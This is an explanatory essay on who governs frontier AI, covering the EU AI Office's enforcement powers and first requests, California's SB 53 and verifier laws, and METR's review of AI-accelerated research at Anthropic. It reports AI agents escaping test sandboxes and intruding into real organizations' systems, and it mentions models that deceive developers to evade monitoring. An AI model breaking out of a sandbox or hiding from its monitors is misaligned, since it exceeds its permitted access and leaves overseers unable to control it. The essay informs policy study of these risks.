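# Who will set the rules for advanced AI over the next twenty years, and how those institutions might be designed

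## What an AI regulator does, and the pressures that shape it

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards, agreements and public agencies that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with ordinary uses, such as software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. A smaller, newer part deals with the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies train, mainly in the United States and China.

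No single institution is in charge of that newer part. The European Commission has an AI Office with the power to fine, and California has its own statute. The US federal government relies mostly on a voluntary accord with the companies. China's regulators vet chatbots before the public may use them, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel. There are proposals for a US licensing office, an industry-funded standards body and an international agency with inspectors. Courts have to work out who is legally responsible for software that acts on its own. It is undecided which of these will write and enforce the rules between now and the mid-2040s.

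### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually set thresholds based on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. California's frontier law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose a "systemic risk".

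Under a compute threshold, a developer can work out its compute in advance, and nobody has to argue over what "capable" means. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match the performance of a model that exceeds the threshold today with roughly a twenty-seventh of the compute, well under the threshold.

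An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, software and networks, with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question and waits, but an agent trying to find a flaw in a program may write code, run it, search the web and try again for hours. Agents can therefore do harm before anyone has sold them, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

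Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors, which can then do the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a strict definition, which requires a system to design and develop its successor with no human intervention. Others use the term once AI does a large share of the research under human direction. A law that relied on the term would have to specify a definition, because the process has already begun under the looser one, but no developer is known to have met the strict one.

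### Six jobs

An institution that governs frontier models can do up to six different jobs:

- Gathering information: collecting incident reports, hearing whistleblowers, demanding documents or questioning staff under oath. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which models they are training now and with how much compute. That anyone still needs to ask is telling.
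- Setting standards: writing down what counts as safe enough, for instance how well a developer must guard its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief can copy.
- Testing models: checking a particular model against a standard, by trying to make it misbehave or by going through the developer's own data.
- Licensing: deciding in advance who may train or release frontier models, or who may audit the companies that do.
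- Punishing breaches: imposing fines or other penalties after the fact, usually with a hearing and an appeal.
- Stopping a model in an emergency: ordering a developer to halt its training, release or operation. An official who does this has to act before the facts are settled, which is why the power needs different safeguards from a power to fine.

A single body doesn't have to do all six. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts international standards but cannot fine an airline. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots, punishes violations and can ground a fleet. A separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, so it is free to criticize the FAA. Pilots report their own near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

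This division of work also has drawbacks. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and after the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, the FAA took two days longer than China to ground it.

### Six questions for comparing institutions

Two agencies with the same list of jobs can differ greatly in what they achieve. Six design questions reveal the difference, and a convenient test case for them is the work of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR is not a regulator, but between August and October 2026 it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with more access than outsiders normally get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms on redaction. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating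 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains the funding, and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, gives the size of the team.

| Question | What to look for | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where does its legal authority come from? | A statute, a treaty, an executive order, a contract, or only the company's consent | Anthropic's invitation |
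| How independent is it, and who pays? | Whether the companies it judges, or politicians who dislike a finding, can cut its budget or dismiss its head | Donations; no fee from Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models (NDTV) |
| What access does it have to models? | Published papers only, or also unreleased models, internal data and staff | Internal data and about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny) |
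| What technical staff does it have? | How many people can judge the evidence for themselves | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny) |
| What can it stop? | Release, training or operation, and how quickly | Nothing |
| Who can overrule it? | A court, a minister, a president, a legislature | Anthropic could strike any non-public information from the report; METR could disclose that it had (METR) |

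An AI regulator needs both information about AI systems and the authority to act on it. An agency that could shut a model down but couldn't examine unreleased systems would learn of a danger only after it became public. METR had the opposite problem, since it could see a good deal but had no authority to order anything.

An institution's founders can also be overruled if their law fails to pass. In the United States, the president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber of Congress, which Wiblin puts at 67 senators and 290 representatives.

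### Three kinds of hold over a developer

Legal authority binds a developer only if the government behind it controls something the developer needs: the place where the developer works, the market where it sells, or the chips it runs on.

A government has the most leverage over developers that operate on its own territory, where it can search offices, question employees, seize equipment and cut the power to a data center. A company can move its headquarters, but its data centers stay where they are, and long-term spending commitments make it hard to leave them. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and much of the spending extends to 2045. Few governments have this leverage over a frontier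 developer. The United States has it over most of the leading ones, and China has it over its own.

For governments outside the countries where frontier AI is developed, the main source of power over developers is control of access to their own markets. A government can fine a foreign company that sells to its residents, or forbid the sale. The European Union depends on this power because, as CFG observes, most frontier development happens elsewhere. A large, rich market makes the threat serious, but big technology firms have repeatedly used the prospect of withdrawing from whole regions as a bargaining tool. Market rules also attach most easily to products, and this weakness matters more as AI does more of the research. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and unreleased, and a foreign government cannot block the sale of a model that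 nobody has tried to sell. It could make market access for the company's other products conditional on how the company handles its internal models, but that rule would be much harder to enforce.

Governments can use the supply of chips to restrict AI developers in other countries. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized processors, which few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading ones; TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan; and ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these firms can block exports to developers it could never inspect, as the United States has done with China since 2022. But smugglers get around such controls, developers keep the chips they already have, and gains in efficiency let them do more with those chips.

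### Five pressures

The first pressure on a regulator is the speed of AI progress, which affects how long any rule stays useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the length of task that frontier models could manage doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that pace held, the length would double nine times, growing by a factor of about 500, while a law that takes three years to pass was being made. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that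 some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The update also found that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train them on those tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real research work is widening. He may be right about the forecasts, but a regulator still has to plan for models that are far ahead in coding and hacking and mediocre at judgment, an unevenness that a single score will hide.

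Automating AI research could change how fast AI advances. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Both estimates are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by allowing for a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The 80% figure is METR's judgment, and much of the evidence for it is not public.

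Whether this turns into a runaway depends on a three-step loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort unless experiments run short of compute, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gains do not shrink too much as they pass through the loop. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first step look much stronger than he had believed, but he still considers a compute shortage plausible later and a runaway "far from inevitable". Even a mild form of the loop makes a regulator's job harder, because the risky work happens inside the company before release, and each faster cycle leaves less time to test one model before it helps build the next.

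Expertise in advanced AI is largely inside the companies that develop it. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which was considered unusually deep scrutiny. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the frontier companies, according to NDTV.

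A dispute over Anthropic's own warning threshold shows why a regulator needs staff who can check a company's calculations. Anthropic had promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it judged that it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR's calculation from Anthropic's private data came to 1.97, and that Anthropic has since stated in a share-offering filing that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold, took the measurements and will decide what follows. A public agency without staff able to redo the calculation would have had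 to accept Anthropic's August judgment.

Rival governments hesitate to restrain their own AI developers because they fear the other side will not do the same. Compliance is hard to check because satellites can find a large data center, as CFG points out, but cannot show what is being trained inside it. Rivalry still leaves room for some rules. Wiblin guesses that some bipartisan measures might win as many as 90 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and his first example is a duty to protect model weights against Chinese theft. He sees no comparable majority for rules that would slow development. These are a commentator's estimates, made before any vote, but the pattern is believable because a government can guard against a rival without trusting it, while a slowdown would require that trust.

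Public alarm pushes the other way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, AP-NORC Center, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults polled in late September 2026 said AI was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Incidents add to the alarm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) cites more than 260 cases of actual or near harm in the AI Incident Database by October, though a count of reported cases also rises when people pay more attention. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to do it, so they may not want a government department to take over.

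It is harder to tell how deep the alarm goes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But only 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high in an October poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high, and most voters still rank inflation above AI. A severe incident could change that within days. Wiblin expects the legislators who then take up the subject to know less about it than those working on it now, and thinks the public may want to see companies hurt. He therefore urges people to draft good laws beforehand.

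## The European Commission's AI Office: a public regulator with power to fine

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or border control, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, including those that frontier developers train. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, restrict sales in the EU and impose fines. By early December, it had publicly confirmed using only its power to demand information.

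### Which models the Act covers

The rules use two compute thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to guidelines summarized in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10^25 FLOPs, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk because it has "high impact capabilities" (*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act). Systemic risks are large-scale harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and models that escape human control among them.

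The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. Article 51 lists more efficient algorithms as one reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards designation, so a fairly small model that makes a capable agent could qualify. These powers largely answer the objection that a fixed threshold goes out of date, provided the Commission notices such models in time.

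The European Commission lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt from some of these. If a model poses systemic risk, open-source or not, its developer must also notify the Commission during development, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* states that the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

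These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce the duties only from August 2026. It applies them to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The Act leaves the details of compliance to a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show by other means that it does. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission must take commitments under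 the code into account when it sets a fine.

### National authorities and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement for products built on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The Office oversees a product if the same company, or another in its group, made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

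The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July 2026, gave the Office exclusive authority over those two groups of products. It also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

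The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. It did give the Office new tasks, and Christoph warned before the Omnibus was adopted that they would worsen a staff shortage.

### An enforcement case, step by step

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover loses control of an agent during a security test, and the Commission suspects that the developer assessed the risk badly. The Office would probably start by talking to the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes technical discussions with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

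The European Commission's first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.

If a provider's reply to a request for information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach it, or by other technical means, including access to source code.

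Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The developer can instead offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. If neither is enough, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict sales of the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

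Article 93 provides for restrictions on sale but does not mention halting training, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in an American data center. The article also has no separate procedure for emergencies. If a company refuses the Commission's call to withdraw a model, the Commission can only fine it under these articles.

The last step is the fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million, or roughly eleven days of sales. The €15 million cap applies when turnover is below €500 million.

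The actual fine could be far lower, since the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The cap is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. If this developer's sales tripled to €60 billion in the current year, the maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1% of that year's sales.

The Commission can fine a developer without first going through every step. It can do so if the developer ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model, fails to carry out a requested measure or otherwise breaches the relevant rules. Article 101 sets the same 3% cap for all of these, not the lower 1% cap that Christoph gives for withholding information or access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The developer can challenge a fine in the Court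 of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The first four months

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the incidents included intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models into three organizations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulated environment, but a configuration error at a testing partner gave the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

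The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in dealings with the Office. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of highly advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

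The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about its duties. According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI product doesn't have to answer and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91, which obliges the developer to reply, so the August requests were binding.

The Commission didn't publish the names of the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said some developers hadn't received requests because officials were already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The Office had decided that the two companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to a Euronews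 report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

On 6 November the Office sent both companies a second round of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents can't by itself give a regulator the full picture, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

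The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

The Commission could take years to impose a fine. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. It opened proceedings against X under that law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in December 2025. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would produce a fine in early 2029.

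It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act places its duties on companies that put models on the market, and it has exemptions for research before release. These agents escaped from tests, and no customer was using them. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

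That argument is easier to accept for a model that the developer later sells than for one used only inside the company, like those behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. If the courts read the research exemption broadly, the Commission will have little authority over some of the riskiest work.

### Staff and expertise

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, had earlier counted 140 staff across the Office, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Office may have hired more people by December. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as worked on safety in Pisonero Hernández's count.

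METR reviewed Anthropic with a team of two and a half, so a unit of 36 could run about fourteen such reviews at once if its staff did nothing else. But the Office must also consider cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control at every developer with a model in the systemic-risk class, and some of those developers will cooperate less than Anthropic did.

For this reason, much of the system relies on what developers report about themselves. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, criticized this in an open letter that Uuk summarizes. They want the EU to be able to check for itself what developers claim about compute and test results.

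The Office also draws on a scientific panel of outside experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent members and that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk or evaluate it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, and its members can carry out evaluations. But it can't open a case or order a developer to do anything, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert.

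### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The EU budget funds the Office, so developers can't cut off its funding, but the Commission's political leadership is in charge of it.

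Supporters of central enforcement point to the EU's experience with privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on national authorities, some of which have drawn criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. Christoph expects the AI Act to avoid that fragmentation. This is a good argument against leaving frontier models to 27 governments, but not for putting the regulator inside the Commission, since an independent EU agency would be just as central.

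A better argument for keeping the AI Office inside the Commission is that the Commission's legal authority is more secure than an independent agency's would be. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in narrowly defined circumstances, so an independent AI agency with real powers might be possible. But deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell requires a great deal of judgment, and developers would probably challenge an agency's right to make that decision. The Commission also has long experience of competition cases against large companies.

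The main argument against the arrangement is conflict of interest. The Commission promotes the European AI industry, and the Office works on innovation as well as enforcement. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. An official who recommends a fine on OpenAI therefore works for an institution that has to consider American retaliation. The threat would remain under an independent agency, but the agency's head could decide a case without being responsible for trade.

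The Google fine suggests the Commission will act against American companies despite the risk. Political pressure is more likely to show in cases the Commission delays or never opens, which are hard for outsiders to detect. The scientific panel would be a stronger safeguard if the Commission had to publish the panel's alerts and explain any decision not to follow them.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

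The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. If the European market is too valuable to give up and making separate versions of a product is expensive, a company will follow EU rules everywhere. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, is an agreement between governments.

Frontier models only partly fit this theory. Training one is so expensive that no developer would do it twice to satisfy two regulators. If a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities or protects its weights from theft because of EU law, users elsewhere benefit too. But a company can easily confine other duties to Europe, for example by labelling AI-generated images only for European users. It can also release a product later in Europe than elsewhere.

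Companies have already released AI products later in Europe, or not at all. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones only in spring 2025, months after the American launch, and blamed EU competition rules. These delays show that companies can treat Europe as a separate market when a rule concerns a product rather than the model behind it. They are not evidence against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not yet apply.

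Many American companies have signed the code of practice. This is the best evidence that EU rules are spreading, but several of these companies had published safety policies and tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the code existed, so their signatures don't show how much they have changed.

American pressure could weaken the effect by making fines less likely. Companies have less reason to adopt costly rules worldwide if they doubt that the Commission will enforce them in Europe. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The decision whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic falls within that period, and Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could increase tensions with Washington.

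The Commission is using diplomacy as well as the market. According to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting, the EU made a new push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, but expected it to take time.

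## California: licensed private verifiers and a proposed power to shut models down

In September 2025 California passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. A year later it set up a system for approving private bodies to assess AI. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed mandatory safety standards, along with powers to limit recursive self-improvement and issue shutdown orders. These recommendations have no legal force. The Legislature had not voted on them by 2 December, and its newly elected members take their seats on 7 December.

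### Why a state could become the main regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are headquartered within an hour's drive. According to the Governor of California (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state. California therefore has territorial leverage over American developers that the European Commission lacks.

Wiblin argues that California could matter more than any other government if AI takes over nearly all AI research as early as mid-2027, which he thinks is possible. The governor and the Legislature broadly agree on AI safety, while a federal law would have to survive a presidential veto. He doubts that Congress will override state AI laws soon, and notes that companies can't move all their researchers out of California in a few months.

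AI companies could leave California over several years, though, and threatening to leave seems to be enough to sway its politicians. In the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025), activists say that politicians weakened or dropped AI protections after technology companies made such threats. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. Many of the largest AI data centers are already in other states, including Texas and Tennessee. California has power mainly over the people who run frontier developers, and that power would weaken if those companies put their new laboratories elsewhere.

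### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to build. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and accept outside audits.

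Newsom vetoed the bill. In CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill*, he objects that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whatever people used it for. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* quotes his other main argument, that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That is a weak reason to cover no models, since it supports covering more of them, perhaps by letting officials designate small ones as the EU does.

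Newsom then set up a working group led by three academics, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the group found that AI capabilities had "rapidly advanced" since the veto and warned that the chance to set effective rules might not last.

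SB 53, also by Wiener, became law in September 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that requires transparency instead of imposing regulatory control. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

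SB 53 requires the same companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer must therefore report on a model even if it never sells it, which covers some of the cases where the EU's powers are in doubt. The public can't read these assessments, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

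SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It also protects employees who report certain risks. But CalMatters describes reportable incidents as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have come about. The statute adds one narrower case, in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and makes a catastrophe materially more likely as a result. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so the company may not have had to tell California.

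The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour, while the EU's maximum fine would equal about eleven days of its revenue.

### Registered auditors and independent verification organizations

Two laws from September 2026 deal with those who check developers' claims. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a more select category, the independent verification organization (IVO).

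The Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, will designate the IVOs. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out its duties under the law, though Newsom has ordered it to move faster. A candidate must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measurements and methods for doing so. Once designated, it must report every year to the agency and the Legislature.

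The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes what an IVO would do. The IVO would assess a system's safety, reliability and security, identify foreseeable risks, and verify that the remaining risk was acceptable given the system's purpose and the people it affects. It would also decide whether the system needed monitoring after release. An ordinary auditor would only check that the system complied with state law.

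The June version also set out how an auditor could lose its registration. The grounds were:

- failing to follow the standards
- misrepresenting something important in an audit report
- a conflict of interest that impairs independence
- poor documentation
- other conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence

That version gave these decisions to a seven-member commission, with two seats for AI businesses and one each for an academic, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. Legislators later dropped the commission, and the agency now develops the procedures and criteria itself, with advice from working groups.

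SB 813 places duties on the agency and the verifiers but none on developers. A frontier developer can choose whether to hire an IVO, and it pays if it does. The bill's first version gave developers a strong incentive to have their models certified by a state-approved body. If a certified model led to an injury claim, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Dropping that protection was sensible, because a lenient certificate could have left victims without compensation. But the final law doesn't reward developers for using a verifier, so demand may be low until the Legislature makes verification mandatory.

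### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a 2023 paper, they proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative to both detailed government rules and self-regulation. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on California's November proposals.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve it. Each car company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better methods than a government department would. The government checks their results and withdraws the license of any that fall short.

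The main advantage of private verifiers is expertise. They can pay engineers more than a state agency can, and they can change their tests without waiting for new legislation. The main weakness is that the government would struggle to judge them by results. Car accidents are common enough that officials can use accident counts to tell a good regulator from a bad one. But an AI catastrophe might have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, so a verifier that missed the danger entirely would probably still have a clean record after a decade. California would have to judge its verifiers by their methods, which would require hiring many of the experts it had hoped to leave to the private sector.

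### Who should choose the verifier

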